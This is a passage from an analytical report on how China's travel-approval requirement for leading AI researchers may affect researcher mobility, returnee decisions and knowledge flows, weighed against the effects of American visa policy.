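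In the DeepSeek studies, by contrast, most people with American experience had returned to China. The results differ because of how the researchers chose their samples. A Chinese graduate who stayed at Google would be unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper, so a study of DeepSeek's authors includes mainly those who came back. The 87% figure is the better guide to what happens after someone leaves.

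That figure may be too high for people leaving now. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that more than 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the share had fallen to about 83% by 2023.

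### Leaving early or staying away

Bloomberg also warned that the policy could push engineers with international ambitions to go abroad earlier in their careers. heise online agreed, adding that some might leave to avoid state intervention like that in the Manus case. This objection is especially strong against individual selection because officials judge people by their importance, so engineers can leave most easily before they become important.

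China could lose a researcher's whole career if they leave early, since many of those who went to the United States stayed there. But a 23-year-old who leaves for a doctorate knows few company secrets. A government concerned mainly with leaks might therefore accept the loss more readily than one that wanted to keep talent in the country.

A Chinese scientist at an American company may also be reluctant to accept a senior job in Hangzhou if it could mean asking permission for every later trip, and perhaps for a spouse's trips too. This is an inference from the restrictions, and there are no known cases of someone refusing to return because of them.

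The people at stake could be unusually valuable. The Hoover Institution update found that the 80 DeepSeek contributors with American experience had the strongest publication records in the group, averaging 4,108 citations, and that most were now in China. Of the 10 returnees Sheehan and Zhuang found, two had founded start-ups, two had taken leading roles at large technology companies and five had become professors at top Chinese universities.

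One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and later started Moonshot AI. His former supervisor recalled that Yang expected to regret it for the rest of his life if he did not try to start a company, according to Zijing Wu's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026). Wu argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China.

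These articles are good evidence against the claim that travel limits will stop people returning, because they show how strong the other reasons to return are. But Yang returned years before the approval requirement, and Liu's article came out only eight days after Bloomberg first reported it, so neither article can show how returnees will respond once they know about the list.

Another concern is the loss of informal contact. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, told CNA that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the practical knowledge that people pass on by working together. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes the remark from CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026). Supporters of the list could count that loss as a benefit, since they want to stop this knowledge from leaving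 China. But when the rule prevents a conversation, Chinese researchers also lose the chance to learn from foreign colleagues.

Li expected elite researchers and founders to remain fairly mobile while students and mid-career engineers became less mobile. The approval requirement would do the opposite, because it restricts the elite first. Li was discussing American visa rules and export controls as well as Chinese scrutiny of travel, so both groups could end up travelling less for different reasons.

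### Effects since May 2026

In its September report, carried by The Business Times, Bloomberg predicted that the extension to families was "likely to exert a further chilling effect" on the technology sector. No available report documents a missed conference, a failed hire or a founder's departure attributed to the approval requirement, though such cases may have gone unreported.

The Next Web reported in May that Moonshot and several other start-ups were considering moving their legal registration from overseas back to mainland China. It attributed this to the blocked Manus sale and to signs that companies registered abroad would find it harder to list their shares in China, so the travel curbs are probably not the cause.

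The figures on where researchers work can't settle the matter either. Sheehan and Zhuang put the share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors working at Chinese institutions at 37% in 2019, and Ma and Yang put it at 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. Most of that rise came before the first reported travel warnings. In April, Fortune (2026) also relayed a Stanford finding that fewer AI scholars were moving to the United States.

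Ma and Yang suggest two causes: more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, particularly for graduate students in science and technology. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma described the shift as both a push and a pull. He has since called on Washington to repeal an order from President Trump's first term that limits the entry of Chinese graduate students, according to 凤凰网. Stan reported that the Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

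If fewer Chinese researchers move to the United States in 2027, American visa policy could explain the fall just as well as the approval requirement. Attendance at conferences in countries that Chinese citizens can enter without a visa would be better evidence. If it fell among senior staff at Chinese AI companies but not among university researchers with similar records, the list would be a more likely cause. Even then, some companies might have cut travel on their own to avoid export control violations, and outsiders wouldn't know which of the missing people had needed permission.
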